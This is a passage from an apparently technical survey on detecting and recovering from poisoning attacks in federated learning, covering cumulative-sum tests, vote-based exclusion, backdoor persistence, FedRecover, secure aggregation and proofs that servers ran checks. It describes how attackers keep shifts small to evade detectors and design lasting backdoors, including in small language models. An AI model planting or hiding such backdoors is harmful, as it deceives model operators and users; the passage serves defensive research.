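For A = 10,000 and δ = 1, the threshold is 9.2 and the delay is about 18 submissions. (The eʰ rule is cautious. A threshold tuned to give exactly one false alarm per 10,000 submissions would be about 7.4, and the delay about 15.)

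The delay grows only with the logarithm of A, so making false alarms 100 times rarer adds nine submissions to it. An operator with many clients may need to make them this rare. If 100 clients take part in every round, one false alarm per 10,000 submissions means one every 100 rounds. Reducing that to one every 10,000 rounds raises the delay to about 28 submissions.

The size of the shift matters much more, since halving it quadruples the delay. The next table keeps A at 10,000 and also shows the effect of how often the client takes part.

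| Shift, in standard deviations | Submissions before the alarm | Rounds, if the client joins one in ten | Rounds, if the client joins one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74 | 737 | 73,700 |
| 1 | 18 | 184 | 18,400 |
| 2 | 5 | 46 | 4,600 |

Training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, so it would usually end before the test could catch a client that joins one round in 1,000, unless the shift was large and the run was long.

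The formula also assumes that honest clients' scores average zero. If a hospital with unusual patients had an average score of 0.6, its sum would drift upwards and set off a false alarm after about 60 submissions. The server can avoid this by comparing each client's scores with that client's own average, but it then needs a warm-up period for every new client. An attacker who knows the test can keep the shift small. With an average score of 0.4, the sum tends to fall, and about 240 submissions would pass before an alarm.

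### Larger shifts are caught sooner

Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Wu (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested a related method that monitors the shared model instead of individual clients. In their version of federated learning, clients average their models with their neighbours' at regular intervals. The test compares the average model over the first s training steps with the average over all t steps so far:

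Rₜ = max over s ≤ t of s · |Ȳₛ − Ȳₜ|

Here Ȳₛ is the average of the model's parameters over the first s steps. If an attack pulls training in a new direction, the two averages move apart. The method sets the cut-off by simulating many attack-free runs and choosing a value that should give a false alarm in about 5% of them. This limit applies to the whole run, however many times the server checks.

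In the main simulation, ten clients trained for 500 steps, and half of them turned malicious at step 250. The researchers varied how far the attack shifted the parameters that generate those clients' data. These shifts are on a different scale from the standard deviations in the previous example.

| Size of shift | Runs with an alarm | Mean step of the alarm | Mean steps after the attack began |
|---|---|---|---|
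| 0 (no attack) | 4.6% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 17% | 401 | 151 |
| 1 | 97% | 412 | 162 |
| 2 | 100% | 356 | 106 |
| 3 | 100% | 335 | 85 |

The clients averaged their models every 20 steps, so the delay was about eight rounds for a shift of 1 and four rounds for a shift of 3.

The mean delay for the smallest attack is misleadingly shorter than for a shift of 1, because it excludes the 83% of runs in which the test missed the attack. Some of the alarms also came before the attack began, as the range that covers 95% of alarm times starts at step 141. A mean delay is therefore of little use without the share of attacks caught.

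Bonnerjee and colleagues also tried the method on handwritten digits, with five clients and a very small model. At step 50, three of the clients began swapping labels, for example calling a one a seven. The test raised an alarm in 90% of runs, at step 96 on average. The clients averaged their models every five steps, so the 46-step delay was about nine rounds. Without an attack, 6% of runs had a false alarm.

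The attackers were in the majority here, which would defeat most comparisons within a round. But an alarm shows only that training has changed course, not which clients are responsible, and a sudden change in honest clients' data might also trigger it.

### Clients that take part rarely

*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* gives a lower bound on how many times a server must observe a client. Suppose an attack shifts a client's updates by an amount b, and the random variation in its updates has standard deviation σ. To detect the shift reliably, the number of observations must be at least:

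(z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / b²

Here z₁ depends on the false positive rate the operator accepts, and z₂ on the share of attackers the test should catch. For a 5% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 1.28. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes 11 observations, and detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes 43. A client that takes part in a tenth of rounds needs about 110 rounds to supply 11 observations.

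In practice, the server will need more, because the proof assumes that the detector measures each update along the direction of the attack, which a real server doesn't know. The formula also covers only a single test at the end of the period. Repeating that test after every submission will raise more false alarms. The cumulative-sum test, however, allows for repeated checking.

The paper's alternative, Multi-Model Rotation, does not require a record of each client. The server trains several copies of a small language model, each with a different random sample of clients. If one sample includes more attackers than another, the copies tend to diverge. The server compares the copies' parameters and their errors on a few test prompts, and can do so after every round, whichever clients took part.

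In tests with 100 clients, each available in 20% of rounds, this method detected a backdoor almost immediately, while a baseline called Flanders took one to three rounds. That baseline flags a round when one recent update lies unusually far from the others. Unlike the FLANDERS method described earlier, it doesn't forecast each client's next model.

Raising an alarm was also easier than finding the source. With five malicious clients and three copies of the model, the backdoor caused only minor disturbances, and the server isolated no copies. Under an attack that added a small bias in every round, the server isolated two copies in one of three runs. In the main tests, the detector's scores were usually worse than random guessing at separating this slow attack from normal behaviour.

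### Voting over several windows

A server can also make many unreliable judgements about a client and follow the majority. Shalom, Leshem and Bajwa (2023), in *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning*, propose the following procedure:

1. In each round, the server finds the parameter on which a client's change differs most from the median change of the other clients, and records the difference.
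2. It averages these differences over a window of rounds. If the average is above a cut-off, it records a vote against the client.
3. If more than half of all votes so far are against the client, the server ignores the client's updates during the next window.
4. It keeps judging clients that it ignores, and readmits them if the share of votes against them falls below half.

Shalom and colleagues state that the server will eventually ignore every attacker and accept every honest client. This requires that most clients be honest and that data be identically distributed. In each window, the probability of a vote against a client must also be below one half if the client is honest and above one half if it is an attacker.

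The result doesn't establish how long this takes. Suppose an honest client has a 30% chance of being voted against in each window, independently of the other windows. After five windows, the chance that most votes are against it is 16%. After 25 windows, or 125 rounds if each window lasts five, the chance is about 2%.

Voting across windows, like waiting for several flags in a row, helps only if the errors are random. If a hospital's unusual patients cause a vote against it in 60% of windows, counting votes from more windows makes its exclusion almost certain.

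Counting all past votes also helps a client that turns malicious late. If a client has been honest for 100 windows without a vote against it, the server needs 101 votes against it for a majority. The client can therefore attack for 505 rounds, even if the server judges every later window correctly. Counting only the last nine windows would reduce this to five windows, or 25 rounds, but the server would exclude honest clients more often.

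The published simulations didn't test this case, because the attacker mixed a false model into its updates almost from the start, and by step 3 the false model made up half of what it sent. In tests on images of digits, one attacker among 19 honest clients could make the shared model label every image a "9", but the shared model stayed accurate with the voting method. Shalom and colleagues measured the shared model's errors, not how many rounds the server took to exclude the attacker.

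### How long the damage lasts

Once the server excludes an attacker, further training can undo some kinds of damage. In Shalom and colleagues' simulations, the model recovered after the server isolated all the attackers. Honest clients' data contradict a model that labels every digit a nine, so each round of honest training corrects it.

A backdoor can last longer because honest clients have no examples containing the trigger, so their training weakens it only incidentally. In the BaFFLe tests described earlier, backdoors planted at the beginning of training faded quickly, probably because the model was still changing fast. Bonnerjee and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Mapakshi and others that attacks starting in later rounds can do more damage than attacks present from the start. A 50-round delay in detection may therefore be less harmful during warm-up than near the end of training, when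 fewer rounds remain to remove the backdoor.

Attackers can also design backdoors to last. Neurotoxin does this by concentrating on parameters that honest training changes little. Subramanian and colleagues also mention Attack of the Tails.

If a backdoor fades slowly, it can keep working even when the detector catches most of the attacker's updates. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a backdoor works on every triggered image when the attacker stops, and its success rate then halves every 20 rounds. It takes about 86 rounds to fall below 5%. If the attacker instead keeps sending an update every round, and the detector misses every tenth one, the success rate never falls below about 71%, assuming each missed update fully restores the backdoor.

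The halving time will differ between systems. An operator can measure it by planting a harmless backdoor in a test run, then ending the updates that plant it and checking how often the backdoor still works after each later round.

### Restarting

If waiting isn't safe, the server can remove the flagged clients and train a new model from the beginning, as FLDetector does. The later the flag comes, the more training is thrown away. In a 1,000-round run, restarting at round 60 wastes 60 rounds, or 6% of the planned training, while restarting at round 900 nearly doubles the total number of rounds.

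Restarting training works only if the server has removed enough attackers. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST tests with plain averaging, the few attackers that FLDetector missed kept both the Scaling Attack and the Distributed Backdoor Attack working almost every time after the restart. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, FLDetector caught every attacker, and the attack's success rate after the restart was 0.3%.

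As published, FLDetector stops checking once it has flagged any clients, so it cannot later catch the ones it missed. An operator could keep it running after training restarts, at the risk of more false alarms and more restarts.

### Rolling back

Returning to a model from before the attack saves more work, if the server has kept one. For the 11-million-parameter model from the previous section, saving a copy after each of 1,000 rounds takes 44 gigabytes, and saving one every ten rounds takes 4.4 gigabytes.

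The server also has to determine when the attack began, which may be long before the alarm. The cumulative-sum test provides an estimate, because the client probably turned malicious soon after its sum was last at zero. In the earlier table, the sum was last at zero at submission 3, and the attack began at submission 4.

Bonnerjee and colleagues' method also estimates when an attack started, but the estimate can be far off. For a shift of 1, the estimates averaged step 265, close to the true start at step 250, but 95% of them fell between steps 144 and 309. Rolling back to step 309 would leave 59 steps of poisoned training in the model, while rolling back to step 144 would discard 106 clean steps.

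It is safer to go back to a point well before the estimate, even though this may waste some training, because not going back far enough may leave a working backdoor in the model. The server would still have to find and remove the malicious clients before resuming, since that method's alarm doesn't identify them.

### Repairing the model from stored updates

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, propose a cheaper way to retrain from the beginning. During the original training, the server stores every shared model and every client's update. After detecting attackers, it removes them and repeats the training, but it estimates most of the remaining clients' updates instead of asking for new ones:

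estimated update = old update + H · (new model − old model)

FedRecover uses FLDetector's forecasting formula, but links the same round of the original and repeated runs instead of two successive rounds of one run. Cao and colleagues found that using one estimate of the curvature H for all clients, as FLDetector does, could leave the repaired model little better than guessing, so FedRecover estimates H separately for each client.

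Errors in these estimates build up over many rounds, so the server still asks clients for real updates at certain points:

1. In the first 20 rounds, every remaining client trains as usual, which gives the server the data to estimate H.
2. After that, every client trains in one round out of ten.
3. If an estimated update contains an unusually large value, the server asks that client for a real one.
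4. In the last five rounds, every client trains again.

In a 2,000-round run, the fixed parts of this schedule come to 222 rounds of real training per client, which saves 89% of the clients' work. The measured savings were close to this, at 88.5% to 88.9% for every client in one test of recovery from a backdoor.

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on four datasets. In one MNIST test, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked on every triggered image, even though the server combined updates with the trimmed mean. Both FedRecover and full retraining reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, and both resulting models misclassified 7% of ordinary images. Replaying the stored updates without correcting them produced models that were little better than guessing, because honest clients had computed those updates from a poisoned model.

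In tests on an untargeted attack, FedRecover was also about as accurate as full retraining even when the detector had missed up to half the attackers or wrongly flagged up to half the honest clients. The exception was plain averaging, where FedRecover was less accurate if the detector had missed at least 40% of the attackers.

If the server has its own clean data, it can instead train the poisoned model further on that data, without help from clients. On MNIST, this method needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover, and it did much worse when the examples were unlike the clients' data.

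The next table compares the options when the server discovers the attack at the end of a 2,000-round run with 100 clients and the 11-million-parameter model.

| Response | Rounds of work for each client | What the server must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 2,000 | Nothing |
| Roll back to round 1,500 | 500 | Shared models, up to 88 gigabytes |
| Repair with FedRecover | At least 222 | Shared models and all updates, about 8.9 terabytes |
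| Train further on the server's data | 0 | Enough clean, representative examples |

Rolling back takes less work than FedRecover if the attack began within about the last 200 rounds and the server can date it reliably. FedRecover works without that date but needs far more storage. Cao and colleagues' tests used up to 200 gigabytes. They estimate that a system with a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds, would need about 100 terabytes even for a small image model. The stored updates also create a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

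FedRecover suits a consortium better than a phone network. In its tests, every client took part in every round, and the remaining clients were available again to help repair the model. A hospital can probably return for another 222 rounds of training, but a phone may take part once and never reconnect.

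## Can updates be checked when the server may not see them or is not trusted?

Most of the detectors described so far need a server that sees every update and that clients trust to judge updates fairly. But an update can reveal a lot about a client's data. In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild clients' training records from unprotected updates, and the results scored 0.78 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. They could also tell whether a particular record was in the training data 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Many systems therefore hide individual updates from the server, which also hides them from most detectors.

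### How secure aggregation works

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. In the simplest version, every pair of clients agrees on a random number called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel in the sum.

Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and 4. All numbers wrap around at 1,000, as hours do on a clock. A and B share the mask 620, A and C share 207, and B and C share 911.

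| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +620 + 207 | 830 |
| B | 5 | −620 + 911 | 296 |
| C | 4 | −207 − 911 | 886 |

The three numbers add up to 2,012, which wraps around to 12, the correct sum. If C sends a malicious update of 400 instead of 4, the server receives 282 instead of 886. Neither number looks suspicious, because the masks make every value equally likely. The sum becomes 408, so the server may notice that something is wrong, but it can't tell which client is responsible.

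If C disconnects before sending anything, the masks it shared with A and B don't cancel, and the server gets 126 instead of 8. Practical systems therefore need extra steps to remove the leftover masks.

Krum, FLAME, FLDetector and FLTrust need individual updates, so they can't run when the server sees only their sum. BaFFLe can, because it tests only the merged model. *ByzSFL* (2025) points out that encryption makes even a simple limit on an update's size harder to enforce.

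There are several ways to recover some of the lost checks, each of which requires trust in something else.

| Approach | What clients must trust | What the system can check |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers compute jointly | The servers don't share what they hold | In principle, anything |
| Clients prove that updates are small | Most clients are honest, and the server follows the protocol | Size |
| An outside auditor screens updates | The auditor | Anything the auditor can decrypt |
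| Trusted hardware | The chip and its maker | Anything |
| Sums of small groups | The server doesn't combine sums to work out single updates | Group averages |

### Two servers that compute together

A client can split its update into two random-looking shares and send one to each server. With numbers that wrap around at 1,000, it might split 5 into 712 and 293. Neither share alone reveals anything about the update. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all the clients, and adding the two servers' totals gives the sum of the updates.

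Multiplication is harder, and a detector needs it to compute lengths and cosine similarities. Suppose the servers hold shares of x = 3 and want shares of x². They also hold shares of a random number, a = 7, and of its square, 49. First they combine their shares of x − a and learn that it is −4, which reveals nothing about x while a stays secret. They then use the identity:

x² = a² + 2a(x − a) + (x − a)²

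This gives 49 − 56 + 16 = 9, and each server can compute its share of the result without seeing a or x. Each server repeats this for every parameter and adds up its shares to get a share of the squared length.

*PRECAD* (2021) uses a standard multiplication method of this kind to check whether each update's length is within a limit. The two servers learn only whether the update passed. Nguyen and colleagues also designed a private version of FLAME in which two servers run the filter on shares.

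*SLVR* (2025) describes a broader set of joint checks. The computing parties sort the hidden lengths of the updates and set the limit at a multiple of the median, so the limit can fall as honest updates shrink. They also test each client's model on other clients' hidden validation data and compare its accuracy with that of the previous shared model.

Comparisons make these methods slow, and medians, sorting and clustering all require many of them. An ordinary program can stop comparing two numbers at the first digit where they differ. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that a computation on hidden numbers has to work through every digit, because stopping early would reveal where the difference was.

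The servers must also not collude. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) doubt that this requirement is practical. They argue that an organisation can rarely isolate its own servers from one another convincingly, and that using another organisation's servers adds engineering work and operational risk.

### Clients prove that their updates are small

With a single server, each client can prove that its hidden update obeys a size limit. The client first sends a commitment, which binds the client to one update without revealing it. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the committed update is within the limit but reveals nothing else about it.

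Ma and colleagues build their proof on the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, while a negative number never is. Suppose the limit is 6 and a client's value is 5. The client can find four numbers that satisfy:

6² = 5² + 3² + 1² + 1² + 0²

A client with a value of 7 would need four squares that add up to 36 − 49 = −13, which is impossible.

However, the cryptography uses numbers that wrap around, so a negative number can pass as a sum of four squares. If they wrap at 1,000, −13 becomes 987, which equals 31² + 5² + 1² + 0². The client therefore also has to prove that none of the five numbers is too large. In this example, keeping them all below 10 is enough, because their squares then add up to less than 500 and can't wrap around.

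To limit the length of a whole update, the client uses the sum of all its squared parameters in place of 5². Limiting every parameter separately takes longer, because each one needs its own set of squares. For an update of about 16,000 parameters, a client using one thread on an Apple M4 needed 2.1 seconds to prove the limit on length and 5.8 seconds for the limits on every parameter. All the proofs Armadillo requires took about 15 seconds. Each client added about 15 milliseconds to the server's work.

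The time each client needs to produce its proof grows roughly in proportion to the number of model parameters. For the 11-million-parameter image classifier from the section on added time, each client would need nearly three hours per round. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and consider very large ones out of scope.

*RoFL* (2021) reduces the work by checking a random sample of parameters. It assumes that a harmful update must exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of its parameters. A sample of about 3,700 then has a one-in-100-million chance of missing all of those parameters, whatever the model's size, although the client still has to commit to every parameter. If an attacker exceeded the limit in only one parameter in 10,000, the same sample would miss them all about 69% of the time.

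### What happens when a client fails the proof

The proof systems differ in how they respond to cheating and in how many times the server and clients must exchange messages per training round. Ma and colleagues compare Armadillo with RoFL, EIFFeL and two versions of ACORN.

| System | Growth in an ordinary client's computing as more clients join | Exchanges per training round | Response to a cheating client |
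|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | With the square of their number | 4 | Removes its update |
| RoFL | Logarithmic | 6 | Aborts the round |
| ACORN-detect | Logarithmic | 7 | Aborts the round |
| ACORN-robust | Logarithmic | Usually at most 9–13 | Removes its update |
| Armadillo | None | 3 | Removes its update |

A system that aborts keeps bad updates out of the model, but a single malicious client can stop training by sending an invalid proof every round.

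More exchanges take longer and can lose more clients, because the server waits for replies each time and drops clients that miss the deadline. If each wait lasts 12 seconds, three exchanges take 36 seconds and nine take 108. If 2% of clients miss each deadline, three exchanges lose up to 6% of clients and nine lose up to 18%. In a simulation with 1,000 clients and 12-second waits, a system that could tolerate losing 10% of clients finished in three exchanges but would have failed with nine.

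Armadillo needs only three rounds of communication because a fixed group of clients helps the server decrypt the total. Each client encrypts its update and splits the key among these helpers. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and the helpers give it only enough information to decrypt the total. The tested version used 512 helpers, which is feasible for a phone network but not for ten hospitals.

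### What a size proof can't replace

Limiting the size of each update prevents a client from overwhelming the average. In the first section's ten-client example, a limit of 0.2 would let the malicious client pull the average down only to +0.07, instead of −0.41.

But the limit does nothing about direction, so sign-flipped updates and backdoor updates of normal length still pass.

A client could probably also prove that its update points in roughly the same direction as a public reference, such as the previous round's merged update. It can't prove how its update compares with those of other clients in the same round, because it doesn't know them. Clustering, Krum's distances and limits based on the cohort's median therefore need joint computation. Tests on the server's private data need it too. A check against a client's history would need proofs that link its updates across rounds.

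The server also has to set the length limit without seeing how long the updates are, so it can't tell how far to lower the limit as honest updates shrink during training.

### An outside auditor

In SecureDyn-FL, which trains a network intrusion detector, clients encrypt their updates and a trusted auditor screens them before the server merges them. The auditor groups similar updates, measures each update's distance from the centre of its group, and checks how much that distance has changed since the previous round. It then accepts each update, reduces its weight or rejects it.

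Soomro and colleagues tested this with 20 clients. On highly non-IID data, the attack success rate ranged from 0.7% to 7.2% across five kinds of poisoning, compared with 2% to 52% under plain averaging.

The paper claims that the auditor learns nothing about the updates, but its description doesn't support this. The encryption it describes in detail allows only addition, while the auditor's distance measure requires multiplication. The auditor would therefore have to decrypt the updates, which it could do because it generates every client's keys. (The paper's overview names a different encryption scheme that does allow multiplication, but the auditor would still have to decrypt the distances to compare them with its cut-offs.) Clients would be trusting the auditor with the information they hide from the server. Soomro and colleagues exclude a dishonest auditor from their analysis, as well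 as collusion among clients or between a client and the server.

Encryption also takes time, at 0.098 seconds per operation with a 2,048-bit key. Encrypting a million parameters one at a time would take a client about 27 hours, so it would have to pack many parameters into each operation. Shorter keys are much faster but less secure. The paper's 2.14-second "detection delay" is the time the model takes to recognise a network intrusion, not the time the auditor takes to catch a bad client.

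### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, that even the computer's owner can't read. Clients verify which program the enclave is running and encrypt their updates for it. The program decrypts the updates, runs the detector and releases only the merged model. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite SEAR as a system that protects updates with such hardware.

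An enclave can run Krum or FLAME as ordinary code, without separate cryptography for every parameter. But clients have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, for example by observing how programs use memory.

### Sums of small groups

A server can also divide a cohort into small groups, use secure aggregation within each one and compare the groups' averages. This needs no new cryptography, but it makes attackers harder to spot. Averaging over a group of ten reduces a single client's deviation by a factor of 10 but the random variation among honest averages by only √10. An update that stood out by three standard deviations would therefore shift its group's average by only about one standard deviation of the group averages.

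Rejecting a group also discards its honest members' updates. Suppose five of 100 clients are malicious and the server randomly divides them all into ten groups of ten. On average, about four groups would contain an attacker. Even if the server identified those groups perfectly, it would discard the updates of about 37 honest clients.

If the server forms new groups every round, it can find a persistent attacker by noting which client is always in a bad group. With one attacker among 100 clients, about nine honest clients share the attacker's group in the first round. On average, fewer than one of them shares it again in the second round, and almost none share it in all of the first three.

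Regrouping also weakens privacy. If one group contains A, B and C and the next contains A, B and D, subtracting the two sums reveals roughly how C's update differs from D's, provided the updates change little between rounds. With enough different groups, the server could estimate every client's update. Keeping the groups fixed prevents this, but an honest client grouped with an attacker would then have its update discarded every time.

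### Proving that the server ran the check

Clients may also have reason to doubt the server. A company running it could skip the check to save time, or exclude a competitor's updates and claim the detector flagged them. The clients can't repeat the check themselves without seeing one another's updates.

A server that clients don't trust can give them a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The proof always passes the clients' check if the server did the calculation correctly, and almost never passes if it didn't.

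Han and colleagues built such proofs into CustodianFL, the detector that runs a strict test only after one that takes little computation raises an alarm. They first convert each check into additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Other operations need workarounds. For a square root, for instance, the server supplies the answer and proves that it is correct. It can show that 7 is the square root of 50, rounded down, by proving that 7² is at most 50 and 8² is at least 50.

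They measured the proofs on a cloud machine with 16 processor cores.

| Model | Proving the first check | Proving the second check | Total | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 12 s | 21 s | 33 s | 3 ms |
| Text model (RNN) | 34 s | 62 s | 96 s | 3 ms |
| Larger image classifier (ResNet-56) | 37 s | 63 s | 100 s | 3 ms |

Each proof is only 128 bytes, so even a phone could download and verify it easily. A round that raises no alarm would presumably need only the first proof. The server could produce the proof while clients train for the next round. This would avoid delaying the clients, but they would learn of any cheating only after they had started using the model.

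These times cover only the second-to-last layer, which holds 0.7% of the small classifier's parameters. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof for the whole model would take about 83 minutes instead of 33 seconds. These figures don't apply to the version of CustodianFL designed for attackers who know the defence, because that version checks the full model and also runs m-Krum.

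The proof system also needs a one-time setup, and anyone who keeps the secret values from it can forge proofs, so the server must not run the setup alone. Clients also need assurance that the server used their real updates, since it could produce a valid proof from invented ones.

Lesaignoux and colleagues solve this last problem by having every client publish a commitment to its update. The server must then prove that it filtered and merged exactly those updates. Their filter scales all the clients' models to equal length, adds them up, and rejects any client whose cosine similarity to the sum is below a fixed threshold. They chose this rule because it needs little sorting or comparing, so the server can prove that it filtered correctly for the whole model.

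For a model with a million parameters and 100 clients, proving would take an estimated 147 seconds and verifying 86 seconds. With 1,000 clients, the estimates rise to 30 minutes for proving and 14 minutes for verifying. This would be difficult on phones, but a group of hospitals that trains for hours between updates could probably accept the delay.

The simple filter did well in tests where 10% to 40% of clients were malicious, though none of the attacks planted a backdoor. On handwritten characters, it classified every client correctly under five of six attacks, and between 81% and 91% of them under the sixth. Averaged over three datasets, the attacks reduced the model's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points with the filter, compared with 1.8 with the same group's earlier detector, which is too complex to prove efficiently.

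(SafeFL lost 22 points on average in the same tests, far worse than its designers' results would suggest. But the training runs lasted only 10 to 30 rounds, so the comparison may have tested little beyond SafeFL's warm-up.)

### FIDELIS replaces the server with a vote

Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025), in *FIDELIS*, remove the central server and let clients judge one another's updates. They record the results on a blockchain, a shared log that no single participant can alter:

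1. Each client uses a public dataset to simulate honest training and records statistics on how the model's gradients behave. It trains a "judge" on these statistics to recognise unusual ones.
2. The clients test all the judges on clean data and vote by encrypted ballot. The judge with the most votes serves for the whole training run.
3. In each round, every client runs every update through the chosen judge and publishes its votes.
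4. The clients merge the updates that more than half of them accept.

Carney and colleagues tested the judge with 50, 100 and 150 clients, a quarter of them malicious. The malicious clients had relabelled some pictures of dogs as cats. From the sixth pass through the data onwards, the judge caught about 95% to 100% of poisoned updates, but its F1 score was mostly between 70% and 75%.

The gap between the two figures comes from false alarms. With a quarter of clients malicious, the figures imply that only 54% to 62% of flags were right and that the judge flagged 19% to 29% of honest updates. Among 100 clients, it would catch nearly all 25 attackers but also exclude 15 to 21 of the 75 honest ones.

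The shared model still classified more than 98% of pictures correctly when up to 35% of clients were malicious, but label flipping was the only attack tested. The model had also been trained on other images beforehand, and telling cats from dogs is easy for such a model.

The time to create the judge grew in proportion to the number of clients. The time to check updates grows faster because every client examines every update, so 100 clients make 10,000 checks per round instead of 100. The test used ResNet-18, so each of those clients would also have to download about 4.4 gigabytes of updates per round, which takes nearly an hour at ten megabits per second.

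FIDELIS also gives up the privacy that secure aggregation provides. Clients encrypt their votes on the judge but not their updates, so every participant can inspect the others' updates. A hospital that distrusts the server may have even less reason to share its updates with competitors.

### When the server must neither see the updates nor cheat

Checking updates while hiding them from a dishonest server is harder than doing either alone. Armadillo's privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server could forward an honest client's encrypted message to a helper along with a false commitment. The helper would report the mismatch, and its report would contain the key to the client's message.

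RoFL and ACORN-detect claim to protect privacy even against a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues point out that neither has a formal security proof that covers the size checks. Lesaignoux and colleagues' method proves that the server did its job, but the server sees every update. If the chip is secure, trusted hardware can in principle address both problems, because its enclave hides the updates and lets clients verify which program is checking them.

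## When and where do deployed systems run the check?

The best place for a check depends on how many clients take part, how often they return and how long a round lasts.

### Hospitals, phones and vehicles

In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) connected three German university hospitals to train a model that outlines tumour tissue in microscope images. On the smaller of two datasets, one pass through the training data took 69.6 seconds and the whole run took 2.5 hours. The run on the larger dataset took almost 14 hours. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* also describes a three-site project, which trained for 50 rounds with one pass through the data per round. *OpenFL* describes a larger brain-tumour project with 71 clinical sites.

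If the German hospitals merged their models after every pass, a five-second check would make each round 7% longer, adding about 11 minutes to the shorter run. Slow detection would do more harm than the added time, because a bad hospital would make up a third of the cohort in every round. With its default settings, FLDetector would start checking only as a 50-round run ended. The same would apply to a small group of banks.

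Three clients are also too few for many comparisons. Krum's guarantee requires at least five clients to cover one attacker, and no client among three can be more than 1.15 standard deviations from the mean. An honest client may stand out too. Leipzig trained on slides from Munich, while the other two hospitals trained on slides from Cologne. Leipzig's test score was 0.69, against 0.82 and 0.75 for the others (1 is a perfect match). A slow wi-fi connection at one site temporarily reduced performance, which a monitor could have mistaken for an attack.

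*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for training models on phones, which then served about 10 million devices a day and typically used a few hundred per round. Training the next-word model for the Gboard keyboard took 3,000 rounds over five days, or two to three minutes per round. About 1.5 million users contributed, which works out at 500 per round if each took part once. A five-second check in each round would have added about four hours to the five days.

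A phone may never return for another round, so the server has to catch a bad update when it arrives. Missing one therefore matters more than adding a few seconds of delay, as long as the check can handle hundreds of updates per round.

Vehicles take part less often than hospitals but more often than phones. In Liu and Papadimitratos's simulation of FedTrident, the detector for road-condition models, the server picked 20 of 100 vehicles in each of 60 rounds, so each vehicle took part about 12 times, or once every five rounds on average. A detector that needs three submissions from a vehicle would take about 15 rounds to get them, a quarter of the run.

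In those tests, malicious vehicles labelled pictures of water-covered roads as dry, an attack that could cause accidents. With 30% of vehicles malicious and plain averaging, one of the models recognised 30% of the water pictures, compared with 78% without an attack, and classified 41% of them as dry. Its accuracy over all six road conditions fell less sharply, from 86% to 79%. With FedTrident, it recognised 75% of the water pictures and classified 6% as dry.

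Small devices can finish training before a slow detector has gathered any history. In *Dataset of round-level federated learning and layer-2 blockchain overhead*, ten Raspberry Pi computers trained a model on readings from body-worn sensors to about 96% accuracy in ten rounds. In a session on another dataset, one round stalled for 244 seconds while the system waited for a blockchain to confirm a transaction, so a five-second check would have added little to the delay.

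| Setting | Clients per round | How often a client takes part | Time per round | Latency that hurts more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German hospitals | 3 | Throughout the run | About 70 s, if one pass is one round | Detection delay |
| Google's phones | A few hundred | About once per run | 2–3 minutes | Detection delay, since there may be no second chance |
| Simulated vehicles | 20 of 100 | One round in five | Depends on the vehicles and their connections | Detection delay, unless rounds are very short |

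### A five-second check in long and short rounds

Suppose a check takes five seconds and the server waits for it before merging. The next table compares a ten-minute round with a two-second one, which sensors on a fast factory network might complete with a tiny model.

| | Ten-minute round | Two-second round |
|---|---|---|
| Round with the check | 605 s | 7 s |
| Increase | 0.8% | 250% |
| 1,000 rounds without the check | 167 hours | 33 minutes |
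| 1,000 rounds with the check | 168 hours | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Ten rounds of detection delay | 1 hour 41 minutes | 70 s |

In the short rounds, the check takes more time than everything else combined. A ten-round detection delay lasts much longer when rounds are long, but it lets a client send the same number of bad updates.

With two-second rounds, the server could merge first and check afterwards:

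| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Round 1 begins |
| 2 s | The server merges round 1's updates, one of them bad, and starts checking them |
| 4 s | The server merges round 2 |
| 6 s | The server merges round 3 |
| 7 s | The check flags the bad update from round 1 |

The server then merges round 1 again without the bad update and resumes training from there. This discards the five seconds of work since the first merge, so an alarm delays training by as much as waiting for the check would have. When there is no alarm, the check adds no delay.

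In exchange, the server has to run up to three checks at once and keep each round's updates until their check finishes. It also sends the poisoned model to the clients in rounds 2, 3 and 4. That may be acceptable if the clients only train the model, but not if they also use it to control machines.

### Before training

A server can also check clients once, before they send any updates. Licciardi, Leo and Carbone (2026), in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, propose a method called Waffle, which checks a summary of each client's data:

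1. The server takes public data of the same type as the clients', adds noise or blur to some of it, and divides it among imaginary honest and malicious clients.
2. It summarises each imaginary client's data and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. Each real client finds the principal components of its own data and combines the main ones into a single typical pattern.
4. The client applies a wavelet scattering transform, which measures how much detail the pattern contains at different scales and in different directions, and sends the result to the server.
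5. The server excludes any client that the classifier labels as malicious.

When 40% of clients were malicious, Waffle caught 93% of them on CIFAR-10, 75% on CIFAR-100 and 58% on clothing pictures. Judging by the published precision figures, it wrongly excluded between 1.5% and 4% of honest clients. A version based on the simpler Fourier transform excluded about 88% of honest clients on CIFAR-100.

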